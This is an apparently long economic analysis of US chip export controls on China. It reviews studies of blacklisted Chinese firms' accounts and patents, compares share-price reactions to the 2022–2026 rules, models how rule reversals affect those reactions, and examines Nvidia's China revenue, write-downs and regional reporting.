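Company accounts show much larger effects than share prices do. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies in the same industries, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. The data include private firms. After BIS blacklisted the companies, their revenue fell by 58 per cent relative to the comparison group, cash by 51 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The fall in revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies blacklisted before 2020.

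If these estimates are right, the Entity List binds its targets severely, though the cause is less clear. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies could not fill orders without American components, or that their products became worse. They also suggest that customers may have avoided blacklisted companies because they looked risky. In that case, a company would lose sales even if it could still get every component it needed.

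A blacklisted company can also move its business to a sister company. If a firm in Shenzhen transfers its contracts this way, its revenue collapses while the group sells as much as before. The firm's accounts would then suggest that the restriction had worked, although most of the business had continued under another name. Albertson and colleagues could not trace such transfers. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered a sister company in which blacklisted companies held less than half.

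Profit and solvency did not change significantly, but these results may overstate how well the companies coped, because the data leave out the worst cases. The sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after the blacklisting, so any that soon closed are missing. The profit estimate also excludes loss-making years, because it uses the logarithm of profit, which is undefined for a loss.

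Larger companies seem to have fared better. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in return on assets or employment among blacklisted companies whose shares trade on Chinese exchanges. Their main estimate is that employment fell by 2.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −11 to +6 per cent, which rules out a fall of a third. These companies typically had about 3,200 employees, compared with an average of 637 in Albertson and colleagues' sample. A large company may find it easier to stockpile components, attract state support or pay a Chinese supplier to develop a replacement.

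### Research and patents

Critics argue that export controls push Chinese companies to develop the technology themselves. The evidence conflicts, partly because the studies examine different companies and measure innovation differently.

The results for blacklisted companies mostly count against the critics' argument. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 of them to companies with similar earlier patents and found that blacklisting reduced the number and quality of their patents, with quality measured mainly by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, so lost collaboration probably did more harm than missing components. Companies with many earlier patents had smaller declines.

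Liu and colleagues report the opposite, with 66 to 97 per cent more patent applications after a blacklisting. But their patent regressions do not adjust for how many applications each company filed before. Over the whole period, the blacklisted companies averaged 32 applications a year and the others 16, so the apparent doubling may largely reflect a difference that already existed. Applications for invention patents, the more demanding category, did not rise significantly. The abstract also reports more patents for the blacklisted companies' Chinese suppliers, but the draft's results show no significant change in the suppliers' applications and 34 to 53 per cent fewer granted invention patents.

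Their estimate for research spending is better designed, because it compares changes over time. It shows an increase of 195 million to 248 million yuan a year per company. But the blacklisted companies spent 684 million yuan on average, while the comparison companies spent 199 million. If both groups had raised their spending by 20 per cent, the blacklisted companies would have added 97 million yuan more than the others.

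Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched blacklisted companies to similar ones for 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending. The blacklisted companies' total assets fell, which may explain why some earlier studies that divided research spending by assets had reported more innovation. If a company keeps spending 100 million yuan on research while its assets shrink from 1 billion to 800 million, the ratio rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The paper's final version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reports no increase in either the spending or the ratio. Individual companies can differ widely from this average. Huawei, for example, raised its research spending from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 162 billion in 2022.

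Hayakawa and Yang also grouped the companies by how BIS reviews applications for licences to supply them. Companies under a presumption of denial received more government subsidies after the blacklisting, while those under case-by-case review built up larger inventories, probably in case the rules tightened. Investors therefore had good reason to expect subsidies, at least for the companies under the stricter review.

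The strongest evidence for the critics comes from an older and milder restriction. In 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled products fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap and the rule bound the buyers. These companies' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent, while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

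Chinese suppliers of the controlled products also responded. Their applications for related patents rose by 361 per cent, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 a year per company. Liu, Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Some of these companies may have become suppliers only because their research had succeeded, which would exaggerate the effect.

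The comparison with importers of dropped products is more convincing than one between blacklisted companies and the rest of an industry, but the products weren't dropped at random. BIS chose which to drop partly by their military importance, and Beijing may have been supporting research into the more important ones anyway. When the study used a closely matched set of companies instead, the increase in patents remained significant but the increase in research spending did not.

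The type of restriction probably explains much of the disagreement. An importer that lost one component in 2007 could still buy most other American goods and work with American inventors. A blacklisted company loses access to nearly all controlled US goods and often loses its American research partners too, so it has more reason to innovate but is less able to. More patents also do not show that a restriction has failed. A company may be filing them because it cannot buy the machine it needs, and it may take years to build one as good.

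## Share prices on the days of the broad chip rules, 2022 to 2026

Economists have studied blacklistings much more closely than broad chip rules. No published event study appears to estimate a cumulative abnormal return for the rules of October 2022, October 2023 or December 2024, or for the H20 licence requirement of April 2025. The only figures for these days are raw price moves from press reports. A reader can compare them with an index, but they have no standard errors, and journalists choose which shares to mention.

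### The nearest formal studies

The closest formal work is a study of subsidies, Kovács and Szunomár's *A technológiai háború nyertesei és vesztesei* (2026), which measured the abnormal returns of leading chip companies at five steps in the making of the CHIPS and Science Act. This 2022 law set aside $52.7 billion for the US chip industry, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. After correcting for correlation between companies, Kovács and Szunomár found a significant rise on 19 July 2022, when Senate leaders chose a quicker route for the bill, and a significant short-term fall on 9 August, when President Biden signed it.

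The signing can hardly explain the fall, because Congress had passed the bill on 28 July and nobody expected a veto. But the memory-chip maker Micron warned of weak revenue on the day of the signing, and Nvidia had done so the day before. A researcher can't use the correction to determine which of two real pieces of news moved the shares, which is also the main difficulty with the chip rules.

In their master's thesis, *Unveiling the Significance of the Semiconductor Industry in Capital Markets*, Volk and Reich (2023) relate 53 events since 2015, including trade restrictions, to the share prices of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They name restrictions as one of the main influences on those prices. However, they measure each event over about a trading week and pool the events, so they don't estimate the effect of any single rule. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines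 the October 2022 rule separately, but uses company accounts instead of share returns.

### The main days compared

The table subtracts the index's move from the share's. This is cruder than an abnormal return, because it assumes every share moves one for one with the index. Nvidia usually moves more than the broad market, so when the market falls, subtracting a broad index's move overstates the loss specific to Nvidia. "Chip index" means the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which covers 30 large chip companies.

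| Date | Company | Share | Index | Difference, in points | Expected beforehand | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to midday 10 Oct 2022 | Nvidia | −11% | Chip index, about −9% | −2 | Limits on its best processors, known since August | Revenue warnings, US jobs data |
| | Applied Materials | −10% | Chip index, about −9% | −1 | Narrower limits on tools | Same |
| 11 Oct 2022 | TSMC | −8.3% | Taiex, more than −4% | About −4 | Narrower limits | Two New York sessions to catch up with |
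| | Tokyo Electron | About −6% | Nikkei 225, −2.6% | About −3 | Narrower limits | Same |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Nvidia | −4.7% | Chip index, about −2% before rebounding | −2.7 or more | Some tightening | Rising bond yields |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Nvidia | −6.9% | Nasdaq, −3.1% | −3.8 | Reports that Washington had dropped the plan | Tariffs, ASML's weak orders |
| | AMD | −7% | Nasdaq, −3.1% | −3.9 | Same | Same |
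| | ASML | More than −7% | Nasdaq, −3.1% | About −4 | Requirement did not cover its machines | Its own results |
| | Applied Materials, Lam Research | About −5% | Nasdaq, −3.1% | About −2 | Requirement did not cover their machines | ASML's weak orders |
| 15 Jul 2025, H20 reversal | Nvidia | +4.0% | Nasdaq, +0.2% | +3.8 | Little | US inflation data |
| | AMD | +6.4% | Nasdaq, +0.2% | +6.2 | Little | Same |
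| 8 to 9 Dec 2025, H200 approval | Nvidia | +1.4% | Nasdaq, 0.0% | +1.4 | Approval, after press reports in November | Wait for an interest-rate decision |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Nvidia | −4.1% | Chip index, −5.3% | +1.2 | Tougher policy after a spying scandal | Chief executive's exit, results next day |

### October 2022: a surprise in breadth

The chip index had already lost 41 per cent in 2022 when BIS released the first broad chip rule, and it fell another 6 per cent that Friday, as Carpenter (2022) reported in *Chip companies are already slumping*. A Chinese broker's weekly note, *美加大对半导体出口限制，看好国产替代逻辑主线* (2022), attributes Friday's fall to disappointing figures from AMD, Micron and Samsung, strong US jobs data that pointed to higher interest rates, and the rule. AMD had just cut its forecast of quarterly revenue from $6.7 billion to about $5.6 billion.

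Comparing a company with the chip index removes much of the effect of this other news, but also part of the rule's effect. The differences of 1 and 2 points for Applied Materials and Nvidia therefore don't mean that the rule had so little effect on them. Applied Materials soon estimated that it would lose about $400 million of sales in one quarter, according to S&P Global.

Part of the October rule was also old news to Nvidia's investors. In late August the government had told the company to seek licences for its best processors, the A100 and H100, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 8 per cent on 1 September. A study of October alone would miss the day Nvidia's investors learned most. They had not foreseen the breadth of the October rule, though. BIS turned instructions to a few American companies into a rule for everyone, added many chipmaking tools, and extended the limits to foreign factories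 that used US technology.

TSMC owns such factories. On Tuesday 11 October, when Taipei reopened after a holiday, its shares fell 8.3 per cent, the largest fall on record according to The Edge Singapore. The company lost about $30 billion in market value (Zou 2022, *China's Semiconductor Stocks in a Tailspin After U.S. Tightened Export Controls*). The Taiex, Taiwan's main index, lost more than 4 per cent. TSMC makes up roughly a quarter of the index and accounted for about 2 of those points, so the other companies lost something like 2.6 per cent on average, almost 6 points less than TSMC.

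The industry's slump probably explains much of that gap. The US chip index had lost about 9 per cent over two New York sessions since Taipei last traded, so TSMC did no worse than chip companies in general. Its own news was good, since it had just beaten revenue forecasts. A better comparison is UMC, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which doesn't make the most advanced chips and so had much less to lose directly from the rule. According to The Vibes' *Asian chipmakers plunge after US unveils China export controls* (2022), UMC's shares fell 7 per cent, only 1.3 percentage points less than TSMC's. Either the rule explains little of TSMC's fall, or investors feared that Washington would extend the restrictions to ordinary chips and other countries.

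Chip companies worldwide lost $240 billion in market value, according to press reports. Caixin Global's *Global Chip Stocks Tumble as Biden Expands Technology Curbs* (2022) links the sell-off to a poor start to the earnings season as well as to the rule, so the $240 billion overstates what investors expected the rule to cost.

Japanese chip shares rose 14 per cent in October 2022, more than four times as much as the US chip index, according to Bloomberg's *Japanese Chip Stocks Outperform US Peers Amid China Export Curbs* (2022). Japanese toolmakers could still sell many machines to China until Tokyo introduced its own controls in 2023. The gap of more than 10 percentage points could have many causes, including the weak yen, but it is consistent with later evidence from company accounts that suppliers in allied countries gained from restrictions on American ones. To the extent that investors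 expected those gains, they expected the US rule to bind American sellers more than Chinese buyers.

### October 2023: mostly about Nvidia

BIS released its revision on a calmer day, and it hurt Nvidia much more than other American chipmakers. *Nvidia Shares Slump as US Strengthens AI Chip Export to China* (Li, 2023) reported that Nvidia fell as much as 7.8 per cent and closed 4.7 per cent lower, while AMD and Intel each lost more than 1 per cent. Business Insider reported that the chip index fell around 2 per cent before rebounding. Nvidia therefore lost about 3 percentage points more than its rivals. This comparison probably understates the effect slightly, because the revision also threatened some of Intel's AI processors.

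The fall must also have been smaller because investors partly expected the revision. Nvidia had been selling its redesigned processors, the A800 and H800, in China for months, and investors could guess that BIS would respond. If they had put the chance of such a revision at 50 per cent, its full cost would be about 6 per cent of Nvidia's value.

The research firm Rhodium Group read the revision as a warning to chip designers against making special processors for China, because later rules would restrict those too. Nvidia designed the H20 anyway, so it evidently expected to sell enough of them to recover the cost before BIS could restrict it.

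### December 2024: a rule milder than feared

A new restriction can raise the shares of the companies it restricts. This happens when investors had feared something worse:

abnormal return ≈ expected loss − actual loss

Suppose investors think a toolmaker is equally likely to face a severe rule that would cut its value by 10 per cent or a mild one that would cut it by 4 per cent. Its share price already reflects an expected loss of 7 per cent. If BIS publishes the mild rule, the shares rise by about 3 per cent, even though the rule cuts the company's value by 4 per cent.

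Investors had feared a severe rule. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering tighter curbs if companies went on supplying China with advanced technology. *Chip stocks plummet amid China trade fears* (Du) reports that the US chip index then had its worst day since 2020, which means it fell further than on the day of the October 2022 rule. Some of the fall was due to other news. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had just said that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence, and ASML published its results the same day.

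On 28 November Bloomberg reported that the coming package would be milder than earlier drafts, and shares in ASML and Tokyo Electron rose. New York was closed for Thanksgiving, so American shares could not react until the next day. When BIS published the package on 2 December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the wider control of foreign-made tools, and American toolmakers' shares rose as well. It is therefore plausible that, as reported, toolmakers gained because the rule was milder than feared. An event study could test this explanation. If it is correct, the gains should be largest for ASML and Tokyo Electron, which had the most to lose under the earlier drafts, and should come mainly on the day of the Bloomberg report.

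The evidence from South Korea is weaker. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix make for AI processors. BizFocusHub reports that Samsung's shares rose 0.9 per cent afterwards and SK Hynix's rose 1.8 per cent, but the Korean market rose almost 2 per cent that day, so neither company beat it. BizFocusHub also reports that Derrick Irwin, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, expected Korean producers to redirect the memory to the United States and other markets. Share prices over a longer window would also reflect the declaration of martial law by South Korea's president that night.

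### What lifting the H20 requirement returned

Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement after the market closed on 15 April 2025. The next day its shares fell 6.9 per cent and the Nasdaq 3.1 per cent, according to I-Connect007's *Stocks Tumble as Nvidia Warns of Major Hit From U.S.-China Export Curbs*. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308 processor. BusinessWorld also attributes the sell-off in chip shares to President Trump's tariffs and ASML's doubts about its outlook.

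A fair estimate is that the requirement caused 2.5 to 5 points of Nvidia's fall, depending on the comparison. Nvidia fell 3.8 points more than the Nasdaq and almost 5 points more than Micron, Marvell and Broadcom, which fell by about 2 per cent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In a market model with a β of 2, the S&P 500's fall of 2.2 per cent would account for 4.4 points, leaving an abnormal return of −2.5 per cent. The $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia announced for unsold goods was about 0.2 per cent of its market value, so investors must have been pricing in lost future sales.

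Tariff news had made the whole month turbulent. Nvidia's shares moved by more than 7 per cent on three of the ten trading days before the announcement. But the gap between Nvidia and the Nasdaq exceeded 3.8 points on only one of the ten days, when a pause in the tariffs sent both up sharply. By the placebo method described earlier, Nvidia's fall relative to the Nasdaq looks unusual but not extraordinary, though ten days are too few for a proper test.

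Investors had little reason to expect the requirement that week. A few days earlier, the press had reported that the government had dropped the idea after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dined with President Trump.

On 15 July, the first trading day after Nvidia said that the government would allow H20 sales again, its shares rose 4.0 per cent and the Nasdaq rose 0.2 per cent. Nvidia's gain relative to the index was 3.8 points, equal to its loss after the requirement. In dollars, the gain was almost 50 per cent larger than the loss because the share price was higher by then. AMD gained 6.2 points relative to the index, after losing 3.9 earlier.

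These two days give the best share-price evidence that any of the rules stopped sales. Lifting the requirement would have been worth little to Nvidia if the rule had been weak, if H20s had been reaching China by other routes, or if Nvidia could have sold them to other buyers. Investors evidently believed that the requirement had reduced Nvidia's sales and that Chinese companies would buy the H20 if they could. This implies that those companies had been going without it, although they may have rented better processors abroad in the meantime.

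The symmetry may be partly coincidence. The reversal came as trade relations were improving, which was good for chip companies in other ways and could explain why AMD gained much more than it had lost. Investors also could not have known that the US government would soon ask for a share of the revenue, or that the Chinese government would discourage companies from buying the H20.

### The H200 approval

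The December 2025 approval moved Nvidia's share price much less. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and became the best Nvidia processor that Chinese companies could legally import, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Yet Nvidia gained only about 1.4 per cent over the two days around the announcement, while the Nasdaq was flat. In 2023, when BIS tightened its limits on processors of this class, Nvidia lost twice as much relative to the chip index.

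The terms explain part of the shortfall, because the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales revenue. If a processor costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, a charge of $7,500 reduces the profit from $20,000 to $12,500, so unlimited sales would restore only five-eighths of the profit lost to a ban. If investors also saw a 50 per cent chance that the Chinese government would block the processors, the expected recovery falls to less than a third. Bloomberg had reported in November that officials were considering allowing the sales, so some of the share-price gain had probably come earlier.

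Within three months, the approval looked less secure. On 3 March 2026, after a report that Washington might limit each Chinese customer to about 75,000 H200s, Nvidia fell 3.1 per cent before the market opened and AMD 3.9 per cent, according to finanzen.at's *Aktien von NVIDIA und AMD im Minus* (2026). Nvidia's fall was twice its gain from the approval, but something else was probably lowering chip shares that morning, since AMD fell further although it had less to lose from a cap on H200s.

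### 16 November 2026: Nvidia's worst fortnight

When BIS published its remote-access rule, Nvidia's investors already had other major news to consider. On 29 October the press had reported US suspicions that a former executive of Nvidia's Singapore customer Megaspeed was passing information to Beijing and had grown close to Jensen Huang. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* reports that the shares fell as much as 8 per cent on Monday 9 November, that the investment firm Bernstein halved its price target two days later, and that Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November.

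That day the shares traded as low as $148.80 and closed at $166.19, down 4.3 per cent, according to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026). They lost about 2 per cent more on Friday. On Monday the 16th, day 0 for the rule, they fell another 4.1 per cent to $156.10, as AktienCheck's *KI-Chips* (2026) reported. Nvidia was due to publish its quarterly results on Tuesday evening.

The choice of benchmark decides whether Nvidia lost or gained from the rule:

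| Benchmark on 16 November | Benchmark's move | Predicted move for Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, β of 1 | −1.9% | −1.9% | −2.2 |
| S&P 500, β of 1.5 | −1.9% | −2.85% | −1.25 |
| Nasdaq, β of 1 | −2.5% | −2.5% | −1.6 |
| Chip index, β of 1 | −5.3% | −5.3% | +1.2 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. If the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily returns had risen to 3 per cent, a modest assumption for a share that had moved by 12 per cent within one day, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of −1.25 per cent runs from about −7 to +5 per cent. A longer window wouldn't help, because any window extending past Tuesday's close would include the reaction to the results.

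The scandal concerned suspected diversion through Singapore, so each report also made a crackdown on sales to Southeast Asia more likely. The falls of 9 to 13 November therefore include some of the rule's effect, and some of Monday's selling may reflect fear of what investigators would find. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts were in China in breach of US law, according to Asianet Newsable. A window that started on 29 October to capture anticipation of the rule would also capture the loss of a chief executive who had run the company for 33 years.

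Huang's departure makes Nvidia's own share price hard to interpret, but AMD, Micron and Broadcom also fell on Monday the 16th, by between 4 and 7.6 per cent. On the day he resigned, AMD and Broadcom had risen while Nvidia fell. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* suggests that investors expected customers to turn to Nvidia's rivals. If the news on the 16th had been bad only for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom should have risen again. Their fall shows that something was hurting the whole industry, and the new rule is the obvious candidate.

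The rule isn't the only possible explanation for the falls. Intel fell 7 per cent, although it sells few of the processors that the rule covers. Nvidia's disclosure that it had sold a quarter of its Intel shares lowered Intel's price after hours, so it doesn't explain the fall during the day. Micron sells memory, so the rule affects it only through its customers. If the rule had been the main cause, Nvidia should have fallen most and Intel least. Instead, Intel fell most and Nvidia least, which suggests either that investors were selling chip shares generally or that they had already priced the rule into Nvidia. These data can't separate the two. AMD, Micron and Broadcom regained 2 to 3 per cent in overnight trading.

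The size of the reaction is also a poor measure of the rule's strictness. Jefferies forecast $44 billion to $62 billion in lost revenue, or 10 to 14 per cent of Nvidia's sales at the rate analysts expected for that quarter. If that loss were permanent and Nvidia found no other buyers, its shares would fall by about as much, but even the raw fall was only 4.1 per cent. However, about 69 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from US customers, who are exempt from the five-country requirement, and its order backlog would offset some of the lost sales elsewhere. A strict rule could therefore cost Nvidia little while depriving Chinese tenants of a great deal of computing power. Baidu fell about 7 per cent and Alibaba about 5 per cent in Hong Kong the next day, which supports this reading more than Nvidia's own share price does.

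Comparing suppliers with large and small sales to Southeast Asia would be a sharper test, and it could leave Nvidia out altogether.

### Reversals and credibility

Washington has reversed several of these measures. When it announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent and AMD's 2 per cent, according to Benzinga. In May, Nvidia rose about 3 per cent on the day the press reported that the government would drop the rule. The H20 requirement lasted three months. Investors who have seen such reversals should react less to the next announcement, and the size of that reduction can be calculated with a small extension of the earlier model.

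Let L be the fraction of its value that a chipmaker would lose if a rule lasted for ever, and r the discount rate. While the rule is in force, the government lifts it at a rate of u per year. After that it reimposes the rule at a rate of w per year. G is the difference in the company's value between the two situations, as a fraction of its value without any rule. The yearly return that investors require on this difference must equal the yearly loss from the rule, minus the amount by which they expect a change of policy to close the difference:

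rG = rL − (u + w)G

Solving for G gives:

G = L × r / (r + u + w)

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the shares fall by the full L if the rule is never reversed. If the government switches policy every two years on average, u and w are both 0.5 and G is an eleventh of L. A rule that would cost the company 10 per cent of its value if it were permanent then lowers the shares by 0.9 per cent, even if it blocks every processor while it is in force. The model therefore predicts roughly equal and opposite moves when a surprise rule is imposed and when it is lifted.

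The H20 episode fits this pattern. If a permanent ban would have cost Nvidia 10 per cent of its value (L), the 3.8 per cent fall implies that u and w added up to about 0.16, or one change of policy every 12 years. If investors had expected a switch every two years, the same fall would require L to be 42 per cent, which is implausible for a company that earned most of its revenue outside China. Investors therefore seem to have expected in April 2025 that the requirement would last. They overestimated its duration, unless the fall also reflected fear of further restrictions.

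By December 2025 investors had seen two reversals within a year, and the smaller response to the H200 approval fits the model. This doesn't prove the model right, because the 25 per cent charge, Beijing's resistance and the earlier press reports would also have made the response smaller. The November 2026 rule doesn't test the model either, because Nvidia's share price reaction to it is too uncertain to compare with the others.

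Frequent reversals also make share prices weaker evidence about Chinese buyers, since a short ban can cause a severe shortage but hardly move the seller's shares. A rule's credibility depends on both its enforcement and its duration, so a shrinking reaction could mean that investors expect Washington to lift the next rule soon, or that they expect it to last for years while the processors reach China through Malaysia.

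## Chipmakers' and toolmakers' reported sales, write-downs and forecasts

Share prices reflect the sales investors expect, so company accounts are needed to check whether those sales took place. Nvidia's shares jumped in July 2025 because investors expected H20 sales to China to resume. The US government issued the licences the next month, but sales under them had brought in only about $60 million by the end of Nvidia's financial year in January 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). That was about 0.1 per cent of a single quarter's revenue.

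### How a restriction enters the accounts

A lost order leaves a company's revenue lower than it would have been, but it does not appear as a separate entry in the accounts. If the company has already made the goods and cannot sell them, it must also reduce their value in its books and record the reduction as a cost, called an inventory charge or write-down. The charge can include purchase commitments, which are binding orders the company has placed with its suppliers for parts and factory capacity.

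Companies calculate a charge from what the goods cost and lost sales from the selling price. Suppose a rule leaves a chipmaker unable to sell 1,000 processors that cost $10,000 each to make and would have sold for $30,000 each. The charge is $10 million and the lost revenue is $30 million. If the rule had come before production began, there would be no charge, but the chipmaker would still lose $20 million in profit. A small charge may therefore mean only that the company had enough warning to avoid making goods it couldn't sell.

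Guidance is a company's own forecast, usually of its next quarter's revenue. Companies also report revenue by country, but they have some choice in which country they assign a sale to.

### The H20 charge

In its filing of 15 April 2025, Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related costs. It booked $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, perhaps because it could use some of the materials elsewhere. The export restriction gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its inventory or fill pending orders, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). The charge lowered the quarter's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by about 10 percentage points. Nvidia (2026) reports a gross margin of 60.5 per cent for that quarter and 74.9 per cent a year later.

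Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. Nvidia had also forecast a $5.5 billion charge, which ended up being $4.5 billion. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*, which reports the sales figures above, mistakes the $5.5 billion for a forecast of lost sales and compares it with the $2.5 billion. Nvidia estimated its lost sales over the two quarters at about $10.5 billion, but it was arguing publicly against the restriction at the time, and some Chinese customers may have been ordering early because they feared a ban.

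In May 2025 Jensen Huang said the H20 had no buyers outside China. By the end of July Nvidia had sold $650 million of H20s to a customer there and reversed $180 million of its earlier write-downs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is 'Clear Buying Opportunity'*. The sale replaced about 8 per cent of the $8 billion in lost revenue, far too little to protect Nvidia from the loss of its Chinese customers.

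### China's share and China's dollars

The table shows Nvidia's revenue from direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026). Most figures for shorter periods are differences between two reported totals.

| Period | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20.2% |
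| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19.2% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9.1% |
| *February to April 2025* | $9.7bn | $44.1bn | 21.9% |
| *May to July 2025* | $4.0bn | $46.7bn | 8.5% |
| *August 2025 to January 2026* | $6.0bn | $125.1bn | 4.8% |
| February to April 2026 | $4.6bn | $81.6bn | 5.6% |
| May to July 2026 | $7.9bn | $96.2bn | 8.2% |

The October 2023 revision hardly shows in these figures. Nvidia's China revenue doubled in the following financial year, almost keeping pace with the 117 per cent rise elsewhere. Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the weaker H20 instead, so the revision bound them more than it bound Nvidia. The effect of the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 is clearer. China revenue fell by $5.7 billion from one quarter to the next, and H20s account for $4.6 billion of that.

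The fall in China's share of revenue exaggerates the damage. Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, the share fell by 10 percentage points, or more than half, while revenue from China fell by 21 per cent in dollars. If Chinese customers had spent $25.0 billion again in fiscal 2026, their share would still have dropped to 11.3 per cent, because revenue from other countries grew by 86 per cent. Growth elsewhere therefore explains about 8 of the 10 points.

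The fall in dollars, by contrast, understates the loss, because it compares Chinese sales with the year before rather than with what they would have been without the restrictions. If Chinese sales had grown as fast as sales elsewhere, they would have reached $46.6 billion, and the loss would be $26.9 billion instead of $5.4 billion. Huang gave a similar estimate in August 2025, when he put Nvidia's opportunity in China that year at $50 billion. A loss calculated from either figure is probably too high, since Nvidia could not have made that many more processors without delivering fewer to other customers. Nvidia's total revenue rose by 65 per cent that year, so the total alone does not show the loss.

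Nvidia's revenue from China then recovered to $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, twice the figure of a year earlier. Little of this came from the restricted processors. According to Nvidia (2026), shipments to China of Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or at most $0.9 billion. Nvidia could still ship gaming and workstation chips to China, but these can hardly account for the other $7 billion or more, because its worldwide revenue from PCs, workstations and similar devices was only $7.2 billion. Much of the rest probably came from networking equipment or from goods that Chinese companies bought for delivery elsewhere.

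### Billing addresses and headquarters

Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it billed the customer until the quarter that ended in October 2025, when it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and restated the earlier years. The billing method made Singapore's revenue look very large because companies had their invoices sent there for chips that went to other countries. The table compares the two methods for fiscal 2025, using billing figures from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*.

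| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3bn | $77.5bn |
| Taiwan | $20.6bn | $23.6bn |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1bn | $25.0bn |
| Singapore | $23.7bn | Included in "other" |
| Other | $7.9bn | $4.4bn |

Even if every customer in the last row of the right-hand column were Singaporean, they would account for only $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. Treating the whole Singapore figure as chips on their way to China would have been a large error. The figure also differs from the $104 billion that Nvidia's own Singapore subsidiary booked in 2025.

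The new method adds $7.9 billion to Nvidia's reported sales to China by including sales to Chinese companies that it had billed elsewhere. This raises China's share of revenue from 13 to 19 per cent, with no change in shipments. Some of the goods may have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, and some to other Chinese companies' customers, since a server maker based in Hong Kong counts as Chinese wherever its servers end up.

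Neither method shows where the chips are. Nvidia classifies revenue only by its direct customers, so if a Taiwanese manufacturer builds servers for a Malaysian data centre that rents them to a Chinese developer, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. The China figure therefore omits chips that Chinese developers use remotely, and usually omits chips diverted to China. Revenue from Taiwan tripled to $27.0 billion in the year to the quarter of July 2026.

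The restated figures do not go back far enough to cover the first broad chip rule, so the older series is still useful for assessing it. In that series, Nvidia's revenue billed to China rose from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, the year BIS issued the rule, to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. The rule did not stop Nvidia's Chinese business from growing, although an AI boom was raising its sales everywhere.

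### Licences that Beijing did not let companies use

A US licence permits a sale but does not guarantee it. In August 2025, after some H20 licences had been granted, Kress said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues subsided. In November she said that large orders had "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to call extracts posted by Climateer Invest (2025). The $60 million that Nvidia earned is 1 to 3 per cent of what she had thought possible for a single quarter.

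Nvidia attributes the missing sales to the Chinese government, which encouraged companies to buy from domestic rivals and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products. After US politicians proposed mandatory security features for exported chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. A Chinese agency also endorsed efficiency standards for data centres that could exclude some Nvidia products.

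The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. On 19 November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 advanced chips, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had requested 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

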